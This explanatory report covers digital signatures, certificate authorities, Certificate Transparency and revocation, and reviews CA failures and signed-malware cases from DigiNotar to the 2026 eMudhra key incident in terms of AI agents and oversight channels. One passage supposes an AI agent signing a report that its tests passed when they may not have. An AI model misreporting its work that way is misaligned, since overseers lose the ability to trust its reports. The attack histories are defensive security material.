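# How Authentication Infrastructure Would Hold Up Against Capable AI Agents

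## What does a digital system check when it decides whom to trust?

Authentication infrastructure is the set of keys, certificates, signatures, login systems and human checks that machines and people use to establish who sent a message, who wrote a program and who may give an order. Browsers rely on it when they open a bank's website, phones when they install an update, and employees when they sign in to a payroll system. AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line, now depend on it too. They log in to services, install software and ask people for permission, and the people who supervise them need to know that messages to and from the agents are genuine.

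### Keys and signatures

Nearly all of this relies on digital signatures. A signer has two keys, which are long numbers that a program generates as a pair. The signer keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anybody. To sign a message, the signer's software condenses it into a short digest, then uses the digest and the private key to compute the signature. The recipient's software computes the digest again and uses the public key to check the signature against it. If a single letter of the message has changed on the way, the check fails. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification for such methods, anyone can verify a signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.

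A successful signature check proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly this message. The check relies on nobody being able to work out the private key from the public one, and on no second person having a copy. NIST warns that the whole system depends on keeping private keys secret, and that following the standard does not make a particular product secure.

A public key is only a number, so it doesn't show whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that the key belongs to a named website, organisation or program publisher. It is signed by a certificate authority (CA), an organisation whose certificates browsers and operating systems accept. The CAs, certificates, rules and software together are called a public key infrastructure (PKI). *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues,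 2008) defines the certificate format used on the internet. Because anyone can check the CA's signature, a certificate can safely travel over untrusted networks and sit in unprotected storage. Under the standard, a CA may accept either a technical test or the applicant's own word as evidence that the name and the key belong together.

### A browser checks a website

Browser makers and CAs have agreed on stricter rules for websites. Before a CA issues a certificate, it must confirm that the applicant controls the domain, meaning the site's address. It might give the applicant a random value to place in the domain's public address records, then look for it there. This proves that the applicant controls the domain at that moment, but not that the applicant is honest or, say, a real bank. Some CAs have relied on weaker evidence, such as a phone call, letter or email to a listed contact, and contact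 records go out of date. Google's *HTTPS certificate industry phasing out less secure domain validation methods* describes the retirement of 11 such methods, which takes full effect by March 2028.

Suppose a customer opens the bank's website. The server sends its certificate, usually with a second certificate for the CA that signed it. The browser compares the name in the bank's certificate with the address the customer typed, and the certificate's dates with the computer's clock. These checks work only if the customer typed the right address and the clock is right. Certificates are public and anyone can copy one, so the server must also sign part of the opening exchange with the matching private key. This proves that the server holds the key, but not that the bank is the only one who does.

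Next the browser checks the CA's signature on the bank's certificate. The signature normally comes from an intermediate CA, which issues certificates day to day under the authority of a root CA. CAs divide the work this way because a root key is too valuable for routine use. Let's Encrypt, the largest CA on the web, keeps its root keys offline and rotates among four intermediates. A valid signature proves that somebody used the intermediate's key to tie the bank's name to the bank's key. The browser has to assume that the CA did its checking properly and still controls its key.

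The browser then does the same one level up, checking the root's signature on the intermediate's certificate. The certificate standard requires that the issuer named in each certificate match the subject of the one above it, that every certificate be within its validity dates, and that the top one come from a CA the browser already trusts.

The chain of proof ends at the root certificate, which carries only its own signature. Anyone could produce such a signature for a key of their own. The browser accepts the certificate because it is in the root store, a list that ships with the browser. Cooper and colleagues treat the choice of root as "a matter of policy", and Google sets that policy for Chrome. Under its *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), Google selects certificate authorities based on publicly available and verified information, reviews them continually, and can remove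 or restrict any that break the rules.

*Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) counts 43 CA owners in Chrome's program. The certificate standard allows, but does not require, a limit on the names for which a CA may issue certificates. Without such a limit, each of the 43 can issue a certificate for any website, so a bank that chose its CA carefully is still exposed to carelessness at the other 42. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch CA DigiNotar issued themselves a certificate for Google's sites, even though DigiNotar had no business relationship with Google.

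### A computer checks a software update

Code signing applies the same tools to programs. The publisher signs a program so that a computer can check who published it and that nobody has altered it since. *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a paper from NIST and the US National Security Agency, distinguishes the developer, who writes the code, the signer, who controls the key, and the verifier, which checks the signature and is usually part of the operating system. When an update arrives, a careful verifier makes the following checks:

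| What the computer checks | What a pass proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The signature on the update | Nobody has altered the file since someone signed it with the publisher's key | The publisher alone controls the key, and meant to sign this file |
| The publisher's certificate, up to an installed root | A CA that the operating system accepts tied the key to the publisher's name | The CA confirmed the publisher's identity properly |
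| The permitted use of the key | The CA issued the certificate for signing programs | The CA set that field correctly |
| The time stamp, if there is one | An independent service recorded the signature while the certificate was still valid | The service's clock and key are sound |
| The version number, if it is signed too | The update is newer than the installed program | The newer version is the better one |

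None of these checks examines what the program does, though somebody may have done so earlier. App stores usually vet a program before they sign it, and the paper advises publishers to review code before signing it and to consider requiring two people's approval. But the maker of the operating system does not vet ordinary applications from independent companies, and the user may have to decide whether to trust the developer. The computer processes a signature the same way whether it followed a month of review or none. Firmware, the low-level software inside a device, typically involves even fewer outsiders, because a single company writes, approves and signs the code and builds the component that checks the signature.

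### Logins, tokens and revocation

Most people prove who they are by logging in, and increasingly they do it through an identity provider, a service that checks a user's login once and vouches for the user to other services. When a customer clicks "Sign in with Google" on a shopping site, the shop sends the customer's browser to Google. Google checks a password and perhaps a second device, then returns a signed statement that includes the account's identifier, the shop the statement is meant for and a time limit. The shop checks Google's signature, but it has no way to check that the person at the keyboard was the account's owner, so it relies on Google for that. Companies use the same arrangement for their staff, so one login may give access to email, payroll and source code.

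After a login, the service gives the browser or program a token, a piece of data that proves a login or permission, so that the user doesn't have to enter the password again at every click. The service accepts the token from whoever presents it, so anyone who copies it can use it without the password or the second device until it expires or the service cancels it. Some services prevent this by binding the token to a device. They require a fresh signature from a key stored on that device, so a copied token doesn't work elsewhere.

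Revocation means declaring a certificate, key or token invalid before it expires, typically because a private key has leaked. The older method for certificates is a signed list of revoked serial numbers, which a CA may publish hourly, daily or weekly, so a new revocation doesn't appear until the next list. The alternative is to ask the CA online when the certificate is used. This picks up revocations sooner, but it shows the CA which websites each visitor opens. According to Let's Encrypt's *Intent to End OCSP Service*, most programs that check online also "fail open", meaning they carry on if they get no answer, so the check is weakest when someone is interfering with the connection. Let's Encrypt shut down its online service in August 2025, mainly to protect privacy (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*).

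Browser makers had by then given up on the standard methods, and all the major ones had built their own systems for distributing revocations, as Ristić (2025) recounts in *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking*. Chrome's system let Google block eight compromised keys of the CA eMudhra in October 2026 without a browser update, although *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) cautioned that many other programs read no revocation data at all. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, calls revocation "an unreliable system" and offers shorter certificate lifetimes as the remedy. Let's Encrypt's optional short certificates last 160 hours, compared with 90 days for its usual ones, though a thief with a stolen key can still do a good deal of harm in that time. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* notes that industry rules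 will cap all website certificates at 47 days from March 2029.

### Trust anchors and oversight channels

Each of these procedures ends at a trust anchor, which is a key, device, organisation or person that a system trusts without further proof and that its other checks depend on. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes it as a source for which trust is "assumed and not derived". The root certificates on a new phone are trust anchors, although the buyer did not choose them and will probably never look at them. If a company's help desk can reset a forgotten password after a phone call, the help desk is also a trust anchor for every account in the company, whether or not anyone has written that down.

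According to the code-signing paper by Cooper and colleagues, an installed key deserves only as much trust as the process used to install, store and manage it. The paper also says that installed keys should be replaceable, because a device with a permanent key cannot recover if the matching private key leaks.

An oversight channel is any route that carries instructions, approvals, reports, alarms or stop commands between people and the AI systems they supervise. A programmer uses one when an AI agent asks for a click on "Allow" before deleting a folder. The agent's software has to verify that the click came from the programmer, who in turn has to be sure that the request came from the agent's software and describes what is about to happen. Both checks depend on ordinary logins, tokens and certificates, which depend on trust anchors.

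### Five ways in which a trust anchor can fail

Cooper and colleagues list five threats to code signing, from stolen keys to insecure cryptography. A slightly different division also covers websites, logins and the people who run them:

1. The mathematics is weak. Chrome plans to stop trusting CA keys of one very common type, P-256, from 15 March 2027, and Hurst connects the decision with an undisclosed advance in codebreaking.
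2. The software that applies the mathematics has a flaw. A program that ignored the field marking which certificates belong to CAs would let any website owner act as one.
3. The private key is stolen. An intruder who copies a publisher's signing key can sign any program in the publisher's name.
4. The key's owner is tricked into signing or issuing. SolarWinds, an American software company, signed updates in 2020 without knowing that intruders had added malicious code.
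5. The people and recovery procedures around the key are deceived. A caller persuades a help desk that they have lost their phone, and the help desk registers the caller's phone instead.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Issuing a new key and revoking the old one deals with a theft, but if the mathematics has failed, another key of the same kind is no better. A device that never releases its key stops a thief from copying it, but doesn't stop the owner from signing the wrong file. The computer doing the checking can't be relied on to notice the problem, because in each of the five cases it may still report that the signature is valid or the login correct.

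### Authentic and true

A valid signature shows which key somebody used. Attributing the signature to a person also requires assuming that only that person controlled the key. NIST says a recipient can show a signature to a third party as evidence that the claimed signatory made it, and this is reasonable as long as the private key has stayed private.

Even a valid signature does not show that the holder is honest or that the content is safe. A fraudster can register an address one letter away from a bank's, pass the domain check legitimately, and receive a valid certificate. The browser will then make a secure connection to the fraudster's site. For programs, Cooper and colleagues note that CAs can refuse certificates to developers known to have signed malicious code, but this helps only after someone has found the code.

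The same limit applies when people supervise AI agents. If an agent signs a report that all its tests passed, the signature can show that the report was signed with the agent's key and that nobody changed it afterwards. A person still has to check whether the tests passed, for example by running them again. Similarly, a manager's signed approval shows that someone used the manager's key, possibly after reading a summary that left out something important.

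## How have certificate authorities failed, and what exposed the failures?

The first large failure of a certificate authority (CA) came to light by luck. Browser makers have since required CAs to use public logs, which have exposed some failures within days, while others went unnoticed for more than a year.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a small Dutch CA that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. Intruders entered its public web servers in June 2011 and from there reached the machines that issued certificates. On 10 July they issued themselves a certificate for Google's sites, including Gmail. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and didn't tell the public or the browser makers about the break-in.

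Somebody then used the certificate to intercept connections in Iran. People opening Gmail reached the interceptor's server first, and most browsers accepted the false certificate because DigiNotar's root was in their stores. Chrome rejected it because Google had built in a short list of the CAs it used for its own sites, a technique known as pinning. At the end of August, a Gmail user in Iran saw Chrome's warning and asked about it on a Google help forum. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, 50 days after the intruders had made it. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, the Dutch government took over running the company, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

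The security company Fox-IT, which investigated for the Dutch government, counted 531 false certificates, for names that included Facebook, Skype and the CIA. That count is a minimum, because the intruders had tampered with DigiNotar's records. Fox-IT also found that about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all of them in Iran, had encountered the false Google certificate. This figure comes from browsers that used DigiNotar's online service to check whether the certificate was still valid. It leaves out browsers that didn't check, and a single address may represent a household or a whole office.

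The DigiNotar breach disproved the assumption that only a CA's own staff can make it sign certificates. All of DigiNotar's issuing servers belonged to one Windows network, so a single administrator password gave access to all of them. The private keys were in hardware security modules, which use a key on request and are built never to release it. The intruders could make those requests themselves, so they didn't need to copy the keys.

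Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, responded by telling every CA in its program to audit its security, eWeek's *Mozilla Demands All CAs Audit Security in Light of DigiNotar SSL Breach* reported. Audits did not solve the problem the Gmail user had found. Pinning covered only a handful of sites in one browser, and the owner of any other site had no way to find out that a CA on another continent had issued a certificate in the site's name.

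### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency (CT) addresses this by recording website certificates in public append-only logs, which anyone can check for false ones. Google engineers Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper published the design in 2013.

Before a CA issues a certificate, it sends a near-final copy to several logs. Each log's operator returns a signed, timestamped receipt that commits the operator to adding the certificate to the log within a fixed period, usually 24 hours. The CA puts the receipts into the finished certificate. A browser then checks the receipts as well as the CA's signature. Chrome requires at least two receipts and by default rejects a public certificate without them.

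An operator could still break that commitment, or quietly delete an entry later. To make this detectable, each log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that commits to every entry. A hash is a short value, here 32 bytes, that software computes from data of any length. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. The log's software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. For a log with four entries, *a* to *d*, the sums look like this:

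- left half = H( H(*a*), H(*b*) )
- right half = H( H(*c*), H(*d*) )
- top hash = H( left half, right half )

Engineers usually call the last value the root hash, though it is unrelated to root certificates. Changing one letter in any entry changes the root hash. The operator regularly signs the current root hash together with the number of entries, and publishes the signed result.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular certificate is in the log. To prove that *c* is there, the log's operator supplies H(*d*) and the hash of the left half. The checker computes H(*c*) from the certificate, combines it with H(*d*) to get the hash of the right half, combines that with the hash of the left half, and compares the result with the signed top hash. A proof for four entries needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log with 2^30 entries, just over a billion, therefore needs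 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. Sending the hashes of all the entries instead would take about 34 gigabytes.

A consistency proof shows that entries have only been added to a log. If the log above doubles to eight entries, its old top hash becomes the hash of the new tree's left half. The operator supplies the hash of the right half, and the checker combines the two. If the result matches the new top hash, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. Less convenient sizes need more hashes, but a proof for a log of 2^30 entries never needs more than 31. An operator who had removed or altered an old entry could not produce such a proof, so the same construction appeals to people who want tamper-evident records of what AI agents do.

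Neither proof stops an operator from showing one tree to a victim and another to everybody else, since each tree would pass its own checks. People can detect this only by comparing the top hashes they have received. Browsers mostly rely on the receipts and leave checking the proofs to specialists, though Cloudflare and Chrome are experimenting with Merkle Tree Certificates, which contain the inclusion proof.

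The last step is monitoring the logs' entries, because log operators add false certificates as well as genuine ones. Large companies run their own monitors. Others subscribe to services such as Cert Spotter, which search each new entry for the customer's domains and alert the customer to any match.

### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

Symantec, an American security company, was one of the world's biggest CAs, and Google estimated that it had issued more than 30% of the web's valid certificates in 2015. On 14 September that year, its Thawte brand produced a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google's staff found it in the logs within days. Symantec said that employees had made it during an internal test, and it dismissed them.

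Symantec at first reported 23 such test certificates. Google found more with a few minutes of searching, and Symantec's next count added 164 certificates for 76 domains whose owners had not asked for them, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016.

In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs Cert Spotter, found another batch of unauthorised certificates. They were traced to outside companies that Symantec had allowed to check applicants on its behalf and had supervised poorly. Two months later Google estimated that Symantec had issued at least 30,000 doubtful certificates over several years. Symantec called this exaggerated and said it had wrongly issued only 127.

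Google and Symantec were counting different things. Google's figure covered certificates whose checks Symantec could no longer vouch for. Most of them may have been correct, and nobody showed that an attacker had used any of them. But Google's figure was more relevant to browser makers, who have to decide whether they can rely on a CA's future work. The case disproved the assumption that a CA with clean audit reports controls everyone who issues certificates in its name.

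Removing Symantec at once would have cut off a large part of the web. Chrome began rejecting the older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October 2018, three years after the first discovery. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

### The registry hijacks, September 2026

In a more recent case, the CAs appear to have followed every rule. According to Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026), attackers compromised the registries for .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa), the organisations that run all the addresses under those endings. The attackers changed the official address records of domains under them, which let them pass the CAs' domain checks and obtain certificates that were genuine in every technical respect. Google says that its own systems were not involved and that it has no reason to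 think the CAs did anything wrong.

The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) searched the logs and found 12 certificates for seven Google and YouTube domains. Let's Encrypt had issued 11 of them and ZeroSSL one. They appeared on 22 September for .gh, 25 September for .sl and 27 September for .as. The total is probably higher. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* cites the news site iTnews, which compared the logs with Chrome's blocklist and counted 32, most of them issued within about 90 minutes of each other in each country's attack. Nobody has independently reproduced that count.

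The logs made it possible to work out what had happened. Google also used them to find other organisations it believes the same attackers hit, including well-known global brands, and blocked the certificates involved. In the records The Hacker News examined, every other certificate for three of the Google domains came from Google's own CA, so the new ones stood out to anyone who looked.

The 12 certificates were also usable for a while. The CAs revoked them between 34 and 159 hours after the first log entry, according to times listed by The Hacker News. Let's Encrypt revoked the two .gh certificates early on 26 September, and the first .as certificate appeared in the logs about 25 hours later.

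Here, the assumption that whoever controls a domain's official records owns the domain was wrong. Every domain under .gh depends on the Ghanaian registry as a trust anchor, and Google could not avoid that dependence by choosing its CA carefully.

### eMudhra, 2025 to 2026

On 17 October 2026, a researcher whom Mozilla credits only as Wayne told the main browser makers that he had the private keys of eight intermediate CAs belonging to eMudhra, an Indian company. Six could issue website certificates and two could issue code-signing certificates. Sectigo, a larger CA, had also signed certificates for all eight, so software could accept them under Sectigo's root as well as eMudhra's.

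Wayne could prove this without sending anyone the keys. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, he signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight keys. Anybody could check the signatures against the public keys in eMudhra's certificates, and eMudhra was unlikely to have signed such a message itself.

The browser makers moved fast. By the timeline in The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026), the rest of the response took about three days:

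| Date and time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October, 18:05 | Chrome's team received the report |
| 17 October, 19:45 | Chrome had blocked the six website keys, 1 hour 40 minutes later |
| 17 October, 20:06 | Mozilla received the report |
| 17 October, 22:59 | Firefox had blocked the certificates, 2 hours 53 minutes later |
| 18 October | eMudhra revoked the eight certificates |
| 19 October | Sectigo revoked its copies, and Apple blocked them |
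| 20 October | Microsoft blocked them, and Mozilla and Google told the public |

The later dates appear in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* and in MK's article *eMudhra certificates carried keys anyone could guess, forcing a global cleanup*. Chrome didn't need to block the two code-signing keys, because it never accepts a code-signing CA for a website.

Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered eight of eMudhra's private keys from their public certificates in under a second on a laptop. A private key of this type should be a random number about 116 digits long, but each of these was below 256, and one was 4. This explained what had at first looked like theft of the keys. The mathematics was sound, but it protects a key only if there are too many possibilities to try, and here there were at most 255. Chrome's 2027 rule on P-256 keys is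 meant to guard against a different problem, a failure of the mathematics. Nothing else about the certificates looked wrong, and they passed every format check.

eMudhra created the keys on 30 April 2025 in a key ceremony, a scripted procedure in which staff generate a CA's keys under supervision. *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes the company's preliminary explanation. A hardware security module first made a set of strong keys, as planned. Staff then rehearsed moving the keys to data centres in the United States and Europe, because some customers wanted their data kept there. A fault in the script left a second, weak set in the module under the same labels, and staff used it to request the certificates. Hochstein finds it ironic that a test meant to satisfy a security requirement created the vulnerability.

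An early warning came in May 2025, when eMudhra published revocation lists for six of the CAs with signatures that didn't verify. *How Does a Private Key End Up Being 4?* (shenetworks, 2026) reports that the company had signed the lists with the strong keys, while the certificates contained the weak ones. eMudhra signed the lists again with the weak keys, which cleared the error, and Mozilla's *eMudhra* ticket about the faulty signatures was then closed as fixed. According to the company, two independent audits also missed the problem (Greig, 2026, *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*).

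Auditors, Sectigo and browser makers all wrongly assumed that every private key was unpredictable. A simple test for tiny keys would have caught all eight.

### What is still unknown about eMudhra

The CT logs contained no website certificates issued under the six CAs before Chrome's block. The Chrome team therefore concluded that nobody could have used a forged certificate against Chrome in its default settings, or against any other browser that requires log receipts. The lack of logged certificates fits eMudhra's statement that it had put only one of the eight CAs into use and had issued no customer certificates from any of them.

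But a forger attacking software that doesn't require receipts would have no reason to log anything. Helme says that the keys were available to anyone who tried for about 17 months, and that there is no way to know whether anyone did. Investigators can look for traces of a key theft, but nobody needed to steal these keys, so eMudhra's records can't show whether anyone had them.

Some attempts at exploitation followed the disclosure. Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) examines evidence of them from the company's network, which carries traffic for a large share of the web. AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026), a machine-written digest, puts Cloudflare's count at about 22,000 connection attempts in one week. In roughly 160 of them, the name in the certificate did not match the site requested. Curious researchers may account for many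 of the attempts, and one week of data does not show what happened in the preceding 17 months.

eMudhra announced on 22 October that it was leaving the international website-certificate business, and estimated that customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates. The Chrome Root Program later wrote in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* that the company had not convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the eight known keys. Chrome had already removed one eMudhra root. It will reject certificates issued under the other if their earliest log receipt is dated after a cut-off. The receipt's date is more reliable than the certificate's, because a CA can backdate its own certificates but not a receipt from a log someone else runs.

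In November, iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported that eight more eMudhra CAs had been revoked and that Microsoft had withdrawn trust. The accounting firm KPMG is investigating for the company, and India's IT ministry has opened its own inquiry. Mozilla's *eMudhra* ticket on the key compromise was still open on 10 November, with requests for information outstanding. It is not yet clear why the rehearsal produced nearly empty keys.

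It is also unclear whether AI played a part in the discovery. Wayne said he found the problem by "playing with some new toys", and shenetworks guesses that one of the toys was an AI model. IANS's *MeitY launches probe into eMudhra certificate incident; CERT-In issues mitigation advisory* (2026) mentions "AI-assisted techniques" as one way to recover the keys. Trying 255 numbers doesn't require AI, but thinking of the test was difficult because nobody expects a professional CA to have a key of 4. An AI agent that can run thousands of unlikely checks would be well suited to finding more mistakes of this kind, either for an attacker or for the CA.

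### What the logs miss

Certificate Transparency detects false certificates but does not prevent them. All 12 certificates in the registry hijacks were in a public log while they could still do harm. Detection also depends on somebody watching the logs. Google has staff for this, but a small company with one website may never have heard of them. Google now advises domain owners to monitor all their domains, including minor national ones they may have registered only to keep others from registering them.

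The main browsers require receipts from the logs, but Helme notes that most other programs that open secure connections check neither receipts nor revocation by default. These programs include command-line download tools, the standard libraries of several programming languages, and the systems that software companies use to build and publish their products. AI agents do much of their work through such tools, so an agent that fetches a program from the command line may have weaker protection than a person who downloads the same program in Chrome.

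The logs offer at least some reassurance about the six website CAs, but they do not cover code-signing certificates, and there is no equivalent record to check for the two code-signing CAs. Greig reports a warning from India's computer emergency team that an attacker with the eMudhra keys could make malicious software appear to come from a trusted publisher.

### Other defences

Browser makers and CAs have added several more protections since DigiNotar. They differ a good deal in which of the four cases they would have affected:

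| Defence | DigiNotar | Symantec | Registry hijacks | eMudhra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA records: a domain's owner lists the CAs that may issue for it | No effect | Could have stopped some test certificates | Little effect | No effect |
| Validation from several network locations | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Browser blocklists | Faster cleanup | Of little use against so large a CA | Protected Chrome users once Google knew | Protected Chrome and Firefox users within hours |
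| Certificates limited to 47 days | About three days less exposure | Much faster phase-out | No effect | No effect on forged certificates |

According to eWeek, the CA Comodo proposed in 2011 that a domain's address records should name its authorised CA, so that browsers could compare the name with the certificate. The CAA standard that eventually emerged has CAs check the record instead, and since 2017 they have had to do so before issuing a certificate. CAA therefore restrains only a CA that is following its own procedures. DigiNotar's intruders had no reason to check the record, and neither would a forger with an eMudhra key. CAA could have helped at Symantec if the issuing software had enforced the check and employees could not have switched it off.

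Google recommended strict CAA records, which list the CAs allowed to issue certificates for a domain, after the registry hijacks. They are worth having because they take little effort to set up and protect against mistakes at other CAs. Their value against a hijacked registry is doubtful, though, because an attacker who controls a domain's authoritative DNS answers can generally control its CAA record too.

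Validation from several locations defends against a different attack, in which an attacker diverts internet traffic near the CA so that the CA's check reaches the wrong server. The CA repeats the check from distant networks and issues the certificate only if enough of the answers agree. Industry rules have required this since 2025. None of the four cases involved such a diversion, so the row of "no effect" in the table is weak evidence of how useful the defence is. In the registry hijacks, the false records were the official ones, so a CA would have seen them from anywhere. Let's Encrypt has checked from several locations since 2020 and still issued 11 of the 12 certificates.

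The maximum certificate lifetime, 398 days from 2020, fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in 2029. DigiNotar's false Google certificate was valid for two years; a 47-day certificate would have expired three days before DigiNotar revoked it. In the registry hijacks, the slowest revocation took 159 hours, so even one of Let's Encrypt's optional 160-hour certificates would still have been valid at that point. The eMudhra case is worse because the limit doesn't apply to intermediate CAs, and a forger with an intermediate CA's key could make a new certificate whenever the last one expired.

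Short lifetimes make it easier to drop a bad CA, which is the stronger argument for them. If Symantec's customers had been renewing every 47 days, Chrome could have stopped accepting new certificates and waited less than two months for the old ones to expire. The same timetable limits how long a CA may reuse an earlier domain check, cutting it to 10 days in 2029. That would help after a hijack, when an attacker's successful check might otherwise remain reusable long after the registry has recovered.

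Browser blocklists gave the most protection in 2026. They also don't depend on the CA's own revocation list, which an intruder at the CA may be able to corrupt, as SANS Internet Storm Center's *Firefox 3 Updates and SSL Blocklist extension* noted after an earlier compromise. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) reports that Chrome blocked the eMudhra keys themselves. This also blocked Sectigo's copies of the certificates, which contained the same keys.

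A blocklist protects only the programs that read it. Jackson explains in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla removed the eMudhra root from its trusted list on 20 October mainly for the benefit of other software that uses the list. The makers of Go, a programming language common in server software, had to issue an emergency release to block the eight keys. The Hacker News' *Go Issues Emergency Update Blocking Eight CA Keys Over Undisclosed Security Concerns* (2026) notes that existing Go programs will still accept the keys until developers rebuild those programs.

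Brian Fox, a co-founder of the security company Sonatype, told Greig that lists of trusted CAs are embedded in dozens of products and that most organisations have no inventory of them. eMudhra's own certificates for the eight CAs expire in April 2040, and old devices that never check for revocation may keep accepting them until then.

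## Why has signed software still carried malicious code?

Attackers usually get a genuine signature for their malicious code. Some have stolen a publisher's signing key, some have altered the code just before the publisher signed it, and others have earned enough trust to sign it themselves. Attackers occasionally forge a signature instead, as they did for Flame, a spying program found in 2012.

### A stolen key: Stuxnet, 2010

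Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) reports that Stuxnet's makers wanted to reprogram the controllers that run industrial machinery and to hide the changes from the operators. The machinery was almost certainly Iran's uranium centrifuges. To stay hidden on Windows computers, Stuxnet installed drivers, which run with the operating system's own privileges.

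The 2009 version of Stuxnet had one driver, which was unsigned. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, dates the first signed drivers to 25 January 2010. They carried the signature of Realtek, a Taiwanese chip maker. A driver from July carried the signature of JMicron, another Taiwanese hardware company. How the attackers got the two companies' signing keys is still not publicly known, so theft is widely accepted but remains an inference.

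Securelist said at the time that revoking the certificates only kept the attackers from signing new drivers, and that Windows would still load the existing ones without any warning.

### Code altered before signing: SolarWinds, 2020

SolarWinds sells network-management software called Orion. Intruders broke into the system that turned Orion's source code into a finished program, and their malware swapped in altered code during that step. SolarWinds then signed the result with its own key, as it did with every update. The source code its programmers worked on stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the change.

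SecurityWeek reported that the malicious updates went out between March and June 2020. The suspected Russian attackers went unnoticed for almost nine months, according to Reuters' *IT firm at centre of global hack says fewer than 18,000 customers*. About 18,000 of SolarWinds' 300,000 customers downloaded an affected version. The company later estimated that the attackers had broken into fewer than 100 of those customers, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. The US government counted roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The two figures differ slightly, but both are less than 1% of the downloads.

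Some customers never installed the update, and others ran Orion on networks with no internet connection. The main reason for the gap, though, is that the attackers picked their targets, and in some of those networks they went on to forge logins. The smaller number measures the known damage, but 18,000 is a better measure of how far the signature failed, since each of those customers received a malicious program that SolarWinds had properly signed.

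### A trusted maintainer: XZ Utils, 2024

XZ Utils is free compression software that most versions of Linux include. For years one volunteer did nearly all the work on it. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful fixes, and over the next two years became a co-maintainer with the right to publish releases.

In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor. According to Duo, a login-security company, the backdoor could let an attacker get past the login check on remotely managed servers. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* points out that the Jia Tan account had both created and signed the release files. Nobody had stolen a key or tampered with a build system.

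Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor by accident about five weeks later. Logins on a test machine were slow and using too much processor time, and he traced the problem to XZ. The main commercial versions of Linux had not yet adopted the new release, and TechTarget quotes Freund as saying that the versions that had were "mostly in pre-release". If the backdoor had gone unnoticed for a few more months, it would probably have reached a large share of the world's servers.

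Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, who may have been one person or a team. Several security companies infer from the account's history that the deception was planned from the start, but the early fixes were useful and would look the same whatever their author intended.

### The npm attacks, 2025 and 2026

Most programs now contain other people's code. JavaScript developers download such code as packages from npm, a registry run by GitHub. A single project may depend on hundreds of packages by people its developer has never heard of.

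In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for credentials. It used any npm credentials it found to publish infected versions of that developer's own packages. It also took GitHub tokens and keys for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services, and posted the stolen credentials on public GitHub pages, where anyone could use them. Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages on 16 September. A week later, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, put the number above 500.

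A second wave in November reached more than 25,000 code repositories, according to Expel's *Stories from the SOC*. Xcitium's *Shai-Hulud NPM Malware Attack Exposes 400,000 Secrets and Underscores Supply Chain Risks* (2025) reports that the security company Wiz found about 400,000 exposed secrets. Not all were usable, but over 60% of the stolen npm tokens still worked in early December because their owners had not cancelled them, even though the theft was public.

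The attacks of 2026 were faster. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of web-development tools, in six minutes. Outsiders noticed within about 20 minutes, but TanStack acknowledged that detection might have taken far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises the project's account. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, reported that in June an attacker infected at least 32 packages in a collection belonging to Red Hat, a major Linux company.

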